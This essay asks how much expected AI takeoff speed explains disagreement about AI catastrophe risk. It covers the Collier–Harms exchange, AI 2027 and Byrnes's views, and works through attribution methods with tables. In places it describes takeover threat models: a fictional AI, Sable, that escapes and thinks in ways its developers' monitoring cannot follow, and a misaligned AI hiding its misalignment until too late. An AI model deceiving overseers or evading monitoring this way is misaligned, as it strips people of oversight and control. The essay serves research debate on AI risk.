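*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers a partial answer. It reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, out of 182 invited. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, which is the concern behind the simple takeoff explanation.

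In 16 of the 25 interviews, researchers also expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, such as limited computing power or data. Since 20 of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the gravest risks, at least 11 must have done both. So researchers can doubt an explosion and still worry about automated research. The overlap doesn't show that these people expect a slow takeoff, because someone can mention an obstacle and still expect AI to get past it. Field and colleagues also didn't calculate how strongly views on an explosion correlated with views on risk, and the difficulty of alignment wasn't one of the main subjects of the interviews.

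They did find that views differed by workplace. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss an intelligence explosion. A PhD student said academics who raised the subject risked looking like crackpots. People who already believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join the companies. If workplaces influence views on both takeoff and alignment, or attract people who already hold certain views on both, survey answers on the two topics will be correlated even if neither view affects the other.

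## Pessimists who expect a slow takeoff and moderates who expect a fast one

No survey has shown whether people who agree about takeoff also agree about risk, but several well-known participants in the debate have stated views on both, which allows a rough test. If takeoff speed explains most of the gap between pessimists and moderates, people who expect the same kind of takeoff should roughly agree on the risk, and pessimists should become much less worried when they imagine a slow takeoff.

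### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book prompted a public argument about this in September 2025. Clara Collier, who is also worried about superintelligent AI, reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk. In the review, *More Was Possible*, she objects that the book's case depends on a fast takeoff, which it hardly mentions and never defends.

She mainly disputes the book's claim that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. She argues that this makes failure almost certain only if today's AI is so different from superintelligence that nobody can learn anything useful from it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks people will have more than one attempt. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but that by 2025 it had already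 spent plenty of time there.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, answered an earlier version of the review in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). That version had called an intelligence explosion essential to the rest of the book, and Harms replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately written their fictional takeover without one. In the story, an AI called Sable considers making itself far more intelligent but decides it can't yet, because it hasn't worked out how to make the improved version share its goals. It becomes vastly superintelligent only well after people have lost power.

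Harms compares the single attempt to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have spotted too late for a second mission. Engineers would have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft, but if the mission failed, everyone would still die. Similarly, ten years of work on weaker AI could teach developers a great deal without giving them a second chance with the first AI that can take over the world. Harms agrees that a long, slow period would help, but he thinks it also matters whether alignment work done one day still applies the next.

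In the comments under his post, Collier conceded that her wording about an intelligence explosion had been too extreme. She argued instead that the book needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. In the book's scenario, Sable's developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. During that time it becomes able to plan a successful escape and starts thinking in a way that their monitoring can't follow.

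Another commenter denied that this was much of a jump. They argued that earlier AI systems in the story had similar thoughts, and that Sable's advantage came from three technical advances, about as many as AI companies have combined in a single new model before. Someone else agreed that the story contains a sudden jump but thought the argument didn't need one, since an update might make an AI's reasoning unreadable without making the AI any more capable.

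Collier and Harms ended up closer to agreement than they had started. Collier said she would agree with the book if it argued only that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she couldn't see how the case could be certain without a discontinuity. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove certainty. He suspected that their deeper disagreement was about whether a misaligned superintelligence could take over at all. Collier thinks AI could far surpass human experts and still be unable to defeat humanity alone, partly because biological engineering requires slow real-world experiments.

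Harms is right that there can be only one critical attempt even if progress is smooth. But Collier's revised objection is about the part of the risk that pessimists and moderates disagree on. Someone who puts the risk at 20% already accepts that gradual progress could end in disaster, so the pessimist has to justify the other 80 percentage points. The pessimist could do that by arguing for a discontinuity. They could also argue that alignment is too hard for present-day civilisation even with a decade of practice, which is how Harms imagines Yudkowsky would answer.

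### What the authors and their institute say

Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and he and Soares say the same in the book's online supplement. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer the title's question "Probably" and call it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed. But they write that takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome. Their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people.

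Speed matters to them mainly because it affects when people have to act. They point out that human ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to finish the journey. If AI could progress like that, waiting to act until it is slightly better than people at everything would leave very little time.

Their institute, MIRI, also argues in *The Problem* that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long, partly because developers can sometimes get ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

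Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards a fast takeoff, so they are not pessimists who expect a slow one, though they say a slow one wouldn't reassure them. They are predicting their own reaction to something they don't expect, and the forecasters in the 2023 study were poor at predicting their own reactions. Still, the prediction fits their earlier statements that more safe practice (Yudkowsky) or a longer endgame (Soares) would change little.

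### Byrnes and Christiano on a takeoff lasting a few years

Steven Byrnes comes closer to being a pessimist who expects gradual change. When Christiano published his list of disagreements with Yudkowsky in 2022, Byrnes replied that he didn't find its arguments about slow takeoff and continuity very reassuring. He expected the danger to come from a more brain-like kind of reinforcement learning, not from the language models of the time. The important question for him was how long after becoming the centre of attention in AI research that approach could produce an AI able to destroy the world. He found both "a couple years" and no time at all entirely plausible, and ten years implausibly long.

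Another reader pointed out that Christiano might not disagree. In the same list, Christiano expects only years, and possibly months, between AI having a large impact and the world becoming unrecognisable. The reader had first thought Christiano expected gradual change throughout, until Christiano explained that he expected a fairly long wait before AI had a large impact, followed by rapid change. This fits his earlier statement, quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, that the gap between AI that produces 50% economic growth and AI that produces 100% growth would probably be "years rather than months or decades".

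Christiano and Byrnes both expect the decisive period to last a few years, but Byrnes is much more pessimistic, partly because he expects people to waste the time. They also start counting at different points, and people who agree on the length of a takeoff can still disagree about how much warning comes before it. Christiano starts when AI is already changing the world, whereas Byrnes thought language models might impress people without changing the world in the ways that matter.

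One participant in that discussion did think that time would make a large difference. Christiano had asked whether expecting AI sooner should change any of his disagreements. The participant thought most of them could stand, but that he should then expect a faster takeoff, fewer useful warnings, a less competent response from society and a significantly higher risk. In Christiano's typical future, as the participant understood it, people are still in charge in 2035, small disasters have alerted governments, alignment research has had thirteen more years, and the most dangerous AI is still at least five years away. The participant gave that world a better than even chance of turning out well, but expected events to happen sooner and faster. That optimism depends at least as much on when AI arrives as on the speed of takeoff.

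### Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff but not certain doom

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In the one the authors thought more likely, developers keep racing and a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, developers slow down by a few months, switch to a safer kind of AI, and align it. Takeoff is extremely fast in both endings, so the authors evidently don't think speed alone determines the outcome.

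They don't think a few months would normally be enough, though, and the people in the happier ending are partly lucky. Lifland explains in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the team tried to write an ending with a much longer slowdown but couldn't make the international politics realistic.

Lifland's median estimate is that it will take two years to get from AI that can fully automate programming to superintelligence, which he defines as AI that beats the best human by twice as much as the best human beats the median one. He also gives about a 20% chance that it will take ten years or more. He thinks a misaligned AI in control of the world would be less than 50% likely to kill everybody, because keeping people alive would take few resources and it might care about them slightly. This probability assumes that the AI is misaligned and excludes worlds where people survive but permanently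 lose control, so it isn't his estimate of the total risk. In the review of Carlsmith's report, his estimate was 30% by 2070, including those worlds.

Kokotajlo is more worried. In a July 2026 interview, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he put his median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will turn on people under current conditions, because a clever misaligned AI could hide its misalignment until it was too late. This makes him a pessimist, although he expresses much less certainty than Yudkowsky, whose estimate is 99.5%.

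The interview also includes a rare estimate of the risk in a much slower takeoff. Kokotajlo's group has proposed a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion and verify that neither side cheats. Superintelligence would then not arrive until 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under this plan at about 15%. If his "more likely than not" refers to roughly the same outcome, the plan would reduce the risk by at least 35 percentage points.

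Not all of that reduction comes from speed. Under Plan A, companies would publish their AI research, many developers would reach the frontier, and governments could extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. A world able to agree on all this would also be unusually competent, and Kokotajlo's group gives anything like the plan only a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo wants to slow the growth of AI's abilities, but the plan would still let economic output double every year. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers to solve alignment alone, but it might be enough if they first aligned human-level AI that could help them.

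Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a clearer example of a moderate who expects a fast takeoff. He says the time he expects between early AGI and superintelligence is pretty similar to that in the AI Futures Project's model. He puts the probability of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and takeover is the main reason he thinks AI might kill people on a massive scale.

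### What "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree on

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025 people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November the two groups of authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement.

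Both groups agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that the world would not be normal if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They consider alignment unsolved, want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and oppose letting AI control critical systems. They also think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

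They all expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction already looks too cautious, because AI systems produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month in 2026.

They disagree mainly about what limits progress. Kapoor and Narayanan think that building strong AGI will require feedback from the real world, which takes time, and that a shortage of real-world data could stop AI from rapidly improving itself. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

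Takeoff speed comes closer to being a crux here than anywhere in the argument over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They also say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI improves itself recursively. Since both sides agree that alignment is unsolved, differing views of today's AI can't explain much of the disagreement.

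Still, Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, about more than speed. They expect other ways of controlling AI to help manage its effects even if alignment remains unsolved. The AI Futures Project agrees for weaker systems but expects those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims. Two are about speed: that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that there are strict limits on how fast it can progress. The others concern whether superintelligence is possible, whether control without alignment is enough, and how much attention speculative or distant risks deserve.

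### The cases side by side

| Person | View of takeoff | Risk estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | A fast takeoff is decently likely, but the outcome is the same either way | 99.5% that AI kills the reporter he was talking to | 2025 |
| Nate Soares | The same; the endgame might last three months or three years | Over 77% by 2070 | 2021 |
| Max Harms | An intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely | No number; catastrophe is the likeliest outcome even if progress is slow | 2025 |
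| Steven Byrnes | Fairly gradual, but over in perhaps a couple of years | No number; mostly pessimistic | 2022–2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Continuous, with a rapid intelligence explosion | Over 50% that AI turns on people; about 15% risk of catastrophe under Plan A | 2026 |
| Buck Shlegeris | Similar to the AI Futures Project's model | About 35% for an AI takeover within ten years | About 2026 |
| Eli Lifland | Two years (median) from automated programming to superintelligence | Under 50% that a misaligned AI would kill everyone | 2026 |
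| Paul Christiano | Reportedly a 60% chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test | 15% for irreversible loss of control within three years | 2026 |
| Clara Collier | Progress may well be gradual | No number; an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies | 2025 |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Gradual, with real-world limits on progress | No number | 2025 |

Agreement on speed doesn't produce agreement on risk. Shlegeris, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky all take a very fast takeoff seriously, but their risk estimates range from about 35% to about 99.5%. The estimates cover different events and periods, and Shlegeris's 35% within ten years could become much higher over a century. But to get near 99.5%, he would have to think disaster almost certain after the first ten years if it hadn't happened by then, which would be strange for someone who expects a fast takeoff.

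People who expect a fast takeoff without expecting near-certain doom are easy to find, but nobody in the table expects both near-certain doom and a takeoff lasting decades. Byrnes comes closest, and the gradual transition he expects may be over in two years. One possible explanation is that extreme pessimism usually requires a belief in fast takeoff plus another belief, such as that alignment is too hard for today's researchers. Another is that a separate belief, such as that general intelligence has a simple core, leads people to expect both a fast takeoff and a catastrophe.

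A handful of exceptions can't rule out a strong link between expected takeoff speed and risk in the field as a whole. Suppose views on the two followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.7, so that differences in expected speed accounted for about half of the variation in views on risk. About one researcher in four would still expect a faster takeoff but less risk than the median researcher, or a slower takeoff but more risk.

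These ten entries aren't a random sample either. Most of these people became prominent in the debate because they hold strong views and write about them. Someone with an unusual combination of views also has more reason to explain it in public. A researcher who expects a slow takeoff and therefore doesn't worry much may never write about AI risk.

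## How much of a disagreement one crux can explain

People who agree about takeoff speed can still disagree about risk, but we can't tell from that alone how much of a particular disagreement comes from takeoff speed. To work that out, we need to know how likely each person thinks a fast takeoff is and, just as importantly, how dangerous they think a fast takeoff and a slow one would be. Few people have published their estimates of the danger.

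### Swapping one belief

An attribution share is the part of the gap between two risk estimates that a stated method assigns to one crux. The simplest method, a swap, replaces person A's belief about the crux with person B's, keeps A's other beliefs the same, and recalculates A's risk estimate. If A's estimate moves a quarter of the way towards B's, the crux explains a quarter of the gap.

When the crux is whether takeoff will be fast, a person's total risk *R* is:

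*R* = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

Here *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, *f* is the risk if takeoff is fast, and *s* is the risk if it is slow. Giving A the value of *p* that B holds lowers A's risk by:

(*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴮ) × (*f*ᴬ − *s*ᴬ)

A crux explains much of a disagreement only if the two people answer it differently and changing one person's answer would change that person's estimate of the risk. Suppose one person gives a fast takeoff a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, but both think fast and slow takeoffs are equally dangerous. Takeoff speed then explains none of their disagreement about risk.

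The formula contains A's estimates of the danger and not B's. Changing B's belief instead can give a different share for the same disagreement.

### The forecasters' views on growth

The 2023 forecasting study gives numbers for one real example, whether world output will grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The first three rows below are the group medians Rosenberg and colleagues published, and the rest are calculated from them.

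| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such growth | 43% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with it | 26% | 0.50% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 19.75% | 0.10% |
| Implied total risk | 22.4% | 0.11% |
| Total risk with the other group's growth forecast | 19.9% | 0.27% |
| Share of the gap this closes, in percentage points | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Share of the gap this closes, in log-odds | 3% | 17% |

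The two groups' probabilities for growth differ by 41 percentage points. The concerned group's risk estimate is 6.25 points higher if growth happens, so adopting the sceptics' growth forecast would lower their overall estimate by 41% of that, or about 2.6 points of the 22.3-point gap in risk between the groups. The sceptics' risk estimate is only 0.4 points higher if growth happens, so adopting the concerned group's forecast would raise their overall estimate by less than 0.2 points.

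The last row of the table, which uses log-odds, reverses the result. Log-odds are the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*), so multiplying the odds by a given factor counts the same whether they are small or large. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe are about 268 times the sceptics'. Adopting the concerned group's growth forecast would multiply the sceptics' odds by about 2.5, while the opposite swap would divide the concerned group's odds by only about 1.2. The difference in growth forecasts therefore explains anywhere from under 1% to 17% of the gap, depending on whose forecast changes and which scale the calculation uses.

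In an appendix, Rosenberg and colleagues tried a related swap, recalculating how informative each question would be to one group if the other group were right about the event's probability. Using the concerned group's probabilities made the growth question about 33 times as informative to the median sceptic, while using the sceptics' probabilities made it only about a third more informative to the median concerned participant. These figures measure information, not the size of the gap, but they are lopsided in the same direction as the log-odds.

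The growth shares are not very reliable, because the medians hide a split within the concerned group. Six of its 11 members thought that growth would lower the risk, so adopting the sceptics' forecast would raise their estimates and widen the gap. Growth's share would be negative for these six, although it is positive when calculated from the medians.

The question also mixes timing with speed. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy over a single year, but not until 2080, would answer "no", as would someone who expects no takeoff at all.

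### An invented pessimist and moderate

Hardly any pessimists took part in the study, so an example of the gap between pessimists and moderates needs invented numbers.

| | Pessimist | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 80% | 20% |
| Risk if takeoff is fast | 95% | 40% |
| Risk if takeoff is slow | 80% | 10% |
| Total risk | 92% | 16% |
| Total risk with the other's takeoff forecast | 83% | 34% |
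| Share of the gap this closes | 12% | 24% |

Takeoff speed explains twice as much of the gap when the moderate's forecast changes as when the pessimist's does, because a fast takeoff adds 30 points of risk for the moderate and 15 for the pessimist. Either way, most of the 76-point gap remains, because the two mainly disagree about how dangerous each kind of takeoff would be.

For takeoff speed to explain the whole gap, the pessimist and the moderate would have to agree on how dangerous each kind of takeoff is. Suppose both put the risk at 95% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one. To reach totals of 92% and 16%, the pessimist would need to give a fast takeoff a probability of about 96%, and the moderate only 7%. Christiano gave it about 30% in 2021, so he doesn't fit this description of the moderate.

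### Averaging over orders

The example involves three beliefs: how likely a fast takeoff is, how dangerous it would be, and how dangerous a slow one would be. Another way to divide the gap is to start with the moderate's beliefs and replace them one at a time with the pessimist's. How much the takeoff forecast contributes depends heavily on which of the six possible orders we use.

| When the takeoff forecast changes | Total risk before and after | Share of the gap |
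|---|---|---|
| First (two orders) | 16% → 34% | 24% |
| Last (two orders) | 83% → 92% | 12% |
| After the risk in a fast takeoff, before the risk in a slow one | 27% → 78% | 67% |
| After the risk in a slow takeoff, before the risk in a fast one | 72% → 48% | −32% |

The last two rows combine beliefs in ways that neither person does. In one, a fast takeoff is nearly always fatal and a slow one is fairly safe, so the estimated risk depends heavily on speed. In the other, a slow takeoff is twice as dangerous as a fast one, so expecting a fast takeoff lowers the estimated risk.

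The Shapley value averages each belief's contribution over all six orders. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game, and here the beliefs are the players. It assigns 18% of the gap to the takeoff forecast, 36% to the risk in a fast takeoff and 46% to the risk in a slow one. These shares always add up to 100%, but the shares from simple swaps may not.

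Averaging still leaves several choices open, including which scale to use. On the log-odds scale, takeoff accounts for 20% of the gap in the invented example. In the growth example, the average share is about 6% when measured in percentage points and 14% in log-odds. When the premises' probabilities are simply multiplied, as Carlsmith's are, taking logarithms makes the order irrelevant, but that doesn't work here because the total is a sum over two scenarios.

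The result also depends on how the analyst describes the beliefs. Instead of listing the risk in each kind of takeoff, the analyst could describe the same beliefs by listing the risk in a slow takeoff and the extra risk from a fast one. The extra risk is 15 percentage points for the pessimist and 30 for the moderate. The takeoff forecast's share of the disagreement stays at 18%, but the share for the risk in a slow takeoff rises from 46% to 92%, and the share for the extra risk is −10%.

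### Why beliefs about takeoff and alignment go together

All these calculations assume that someone can change their mind about takeoff without changing their other beliefs. But people who expect a fast takeoff also tend to think alignment is hard, and there are at least four possible reasons for this:

- one belief leads to the other;
- both follow from a deeper belief;
- people adopt both from a group they trust;
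- people have already decided how great the danger is, and choose answers that fit.

A person's view of takeoff speed can change how hard they think alignment is, as in Collier's argument about repeated attempts, which Harms quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED*.

Beliefs about how hard alignment is can also influence expectations about AI's development. Steven Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that he hadn't appreciated how much until recently. In his own earlier essay about defending the world against out-of-control AI, he had implicitly assumed that alignment is hard. He thinks several of Soares's disaster scenarios share this assumption, which makes them less independent than they look.

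### Byrnes on a new kind of algorithm

Byrnes is also the clearest example of someone with a deeper belief behind both views. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is that the instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and that humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one brain design. He expects somebody to find a similar algorithm eventually and build what he calls brain-like AGI.

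He thinks a human-level system using such an algorithm might need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. Once the approach started to look impressive, reaching superintelligence might take just 0 to 30 person-years of further research, whereas *AI 2027*, by his account, assumes millions. He expects the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take two years at most, and doesn't rule out it happening within a single training run.

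None of this requires AI to improve itself. Byrnes thinks the decisive step will already have happened by the time AI is good enough at AI research to do that.

Byrnes calls this takeoff "very sharp", though two years is close to the "couple of years" he has mentioned elsewhere. So he is a weaker example of a pessimist who expects gradual change than some of his other remarks suggest.

Byrnes thinks alignment is hard because of the same algorithm. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating what people write, so he thinks kind behaviour in a model usually comes from the same patterns as kind behaviour in people. A brain-like AI would get its goals from reinforcement learning, with a reward function that programmers write. If it watched people queue politely for ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream but wouldn't start to care about being polite. He says nobody yet knows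 how to write a reward function that would make it care.

His views on society's response follow from the algorithm too. If training needs so little hardware, tens of thousands of groups could do it, and governments couldn't control the technology by watching large data centres. Speed makes alignment even harder, because he expects that by the time brain-like AI could help much with alignment research, it would find it easier to invent superintelligence. So his beliefs go together partly because they follow from the same view of the algorithm and partly because one leads to another.

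One critic, commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that a new algorithm is possible but expects weaker versions to come first. Developers would combine these with language models and run them on huge clusters, and the resulting systems could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic adds that even in the board game Go, getting from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's probably took 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

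Another commenter disputes only the part about alignment, suggesting that if the AI is really like a brain, perhaps developers could make it altruistic in the way some people are. The commenter thinks handing the world to a large number of very kind geniuses sounds like a decent plan. Byrnes is doing related research into how the brain's reward system produces compassion, but he considers the problem unsolved.

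Sharing both conclusions doesn't produce equal pessimism either. Byrnes is less pessimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky, and gives three main reasons:

- Programmers will choose an AI's basic drives directly, whereas evolution shaped human behaviour through an extra step.
- A superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about the eventual outcome.
- A wider range of goals would be good enough.

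None of these reasons is about speed.

Byrnes also describes something close to a swap. He had long found it hard to understand how people who focus on language models could put the risk at 50% or less. Much of what Christiano and others write makes more sense to him if he imagines that Anthropic's model Claude, which seems basically nice, keeps getting smarter until it is AGI, and that developers can easily make it care about people's interests. He changes the kind of AI and the difficulty of alignment, but doesn't mention takeoff speed. He gives no numbers, so we can't calculate what share of the disagreement these changes explain, but the exercise suggests that speed is not his main disagreement with the moderates.

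Evidence against a deeper belief can also weaken several conclusions at once. Byrnes predicted in 2025 that language models would remain ordinary research aids, comparable to search engines and programming software. The mathematical results of 2026 count strongly against that prediction. If language models turn out to be enough for superintelligence, his main argument for a sudden takeoff loses its force, and so does part of his argument about alignment. He would still worry, because he expects further reinforcement learning to make language models more ruthless.

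A different kind of belief may underlie Yudkowsky's views on both takeoff and alignment. A participant in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* observed that his arguments about both rely on strong regularities that he expects to hold in every possible future. Someone who doubts such regularities in general could reject both arguments for the same reason.

### When people follow their peers

The forecasters' answers suggest that their peers' opinions matter too, since the most informative 2030 question for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. If the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

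Neither side would learn nearly as much from the other side's experts as from its own. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that alignment researchers seem to think very differently. Since they hadn't convinced him so far, he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds. The concerned participants were somewhat more willing to learn from superforecasters.

The finding for the concerned group holds up fairly well when the researchers resample the participants. The finding for the sceptics is less robust, because the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in only about 75% of the samples.

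The Forecasting Research Institute thinks participants who follow their peers are more likely to be treating them as a source of information than conforming. If people whose judgement you trust become much more worried, they have probably learned something surprising. One sceptic did this on a small scale during the project, raising their estimate of one part of the risk after learning that another person's estimate was much higher than expected.

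Both kinds of influence could make people's views on different cruxes correlate. Someone who trusts alignment researchers about the difficulty of alignment will probably trust them about takeoff too, and may adopt both views without seeing any connection between them. But the study asked participants only how they would react to a change in their peers' overall estimates, so it didn't test whether they also copy their peers' views on particular cruxes.

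There is less evidence about people who first decide how dangerous AI is. One sceptic thought the concerned participants found it much easier to imagine disasters than harmless futures, and that this bias distorted their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions motivated reasoning as one possible reason why so many hours of debate changed so little, but its study wasn't designed to detect it. It can also be reasonable to fit some answers to a conclusion, as Carlsmith did when he kept the two versions of his argument consistent.

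### What stays fixed

Another invented example shows how much these explanations matter. Two people agree about how dangerous each combination of takeoff and alignment would be, and disagree only about which combination is likely.

| Takeoff and alignment | Risk, according to both | Pessimist's probability | Moderate's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, hard alignment | 95% | 70% | 10% |
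| Fast takeoff, easy alignment | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Slow takeoff, hard alignment | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| Slow takeoff, easy alignment | 5% | 10% | 70% |
| **Total risk** | | **77%** | **23%** |

The pessimist assigns an 80% probability to a fast takeoff and 80% to hard alignment, and the moderate assigns 20% to each. A fast takeoff raises the risk by ten percentage points whether alignment is hard or easy. If the pessimist adopts the moderate's takeoff forecast but keeps 80% for hard alignment, the pessimist's total risk estimate falls only from 77% to 71%. Takeoff then explains 11% of the gap between the two risk estimates.

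A survey that asked only about takeoff would give a much larger figure. The pessimist would report a risk of 85% in a fast takeoff and 45% in a slow one, because the pessimist thinks alignment is usually hard in a fast takeoff and hard only half the time in a slow one. With those numbers, adopting the moderate's takeoff forecast lowers the pessimist's total risk to 53%, so takeoff explains 44% of the gap. By the same method, alignment would explain 93% of the gap in a survey that asked only about alignment. The two shares add up to 137% because both count the overlap between takeoff and alignment.

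The right figure depends on why the pessimist's beliefs go together. Suppose new evidence convinces the pessimist that the chance of a fast takeoff is only 20%.

| Why the beliefs go together | What happens to the belief about alignment | New risk | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed makes alignment harder | Alignment looks easier, because there is more time | 53% | 44% |
| Both follow from a deeper belief | It changes only if the evidence also counts against the deeper belief | 53% or 71% | 44% or 11% |
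| Both come from a trusted group | It stays the same unless the group changes its mind | 71% | 11% |
| The conclusion came first | The pessimist raises the chance of hard alignment to 87.5% to compensate | 77% | 0% |

The row about a deeper belief has two answers because it matters why takeoff is slow. If researchers discovered that no simple core of intelligence exists, Byrnes would also have reason to become more hopeful about alignment. If takeoff were slow because of a treaty or a chip shortage, the new algorithm could be just as hard to align when it arrived. An analyst could also assign the whole gap to the deeper belief and none to takeoff, since changing that belief would change everything that follows from it.

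This affects the growth example too. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the risk "conditional on" an event, which could mean the effect of the event alone or everything participants would infer about the world from it. Most seem to have used the broader reading. Someone who imagines 15% growth may therefore also imagine that alignment has gone well, or that dangerous AI is close. The figures in the growth table partly reflect participants' beliefs about alignment, so a swap doesn't isolate the effect of growth.

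### The forecasts nobody collected

To separate these effects, researchers would need joint conditional forecasts, which cover combinations of answers. For takeoff and alignment, each person would have to give seven numbers: the chance of a fast takeoff, the chance of hard alignment in a fast takeoff and in a slow one, and the risk in each of the four combinations. The 2023 study collected no forecasts of this kind because participants considered each question separately, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how closely the answers are related.

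Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term crux could explain roughly 5–10% of the disagreement. Without joint forecasts, the study's results for different cruxes can't be added together. Ten such cruxes might explain most of the disagreement if they were unrelated, but hardly more than a single crux does if they all reflected the same belief.

The seven numbers would show whether takeoff explains 11% or 44% of the gap under each method, but not why the beliefs go together. To find that out, researchers could also ask about the suspected deeper belief. For example, they could ask Byrnes how hard alignment would be in a fast and in a slow takeoff, once assuming that brain-like AI comes first and once assuming that language models are enough. If speed made no difference to his answers under either assumption, the kind of AI would explain why his beliefs about speed and alignment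 go together. If it still made a difference, speed itself would probably be part of the reason.

Group influence and prior conclusions are harder to detect by asking people about themselves. Researchers could interview the same people before and after they join an AI company or a safety organisation, to see whether their views on takeoff and alignment change together. They could also show people new evidence about speed alone. Someone who accepts the evidence but keeps the same estimate of total risk, and now thinks alignment is harder, probably started from the conclusion.

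With four yes-or-no cruxes instead of two, each person would have to give 31 numbers, and with ten cruxes they would have to give 2,047. So researchers would have to choose a few cruxes in advance, and any deeper belief that nobody thought to include would still be missing.
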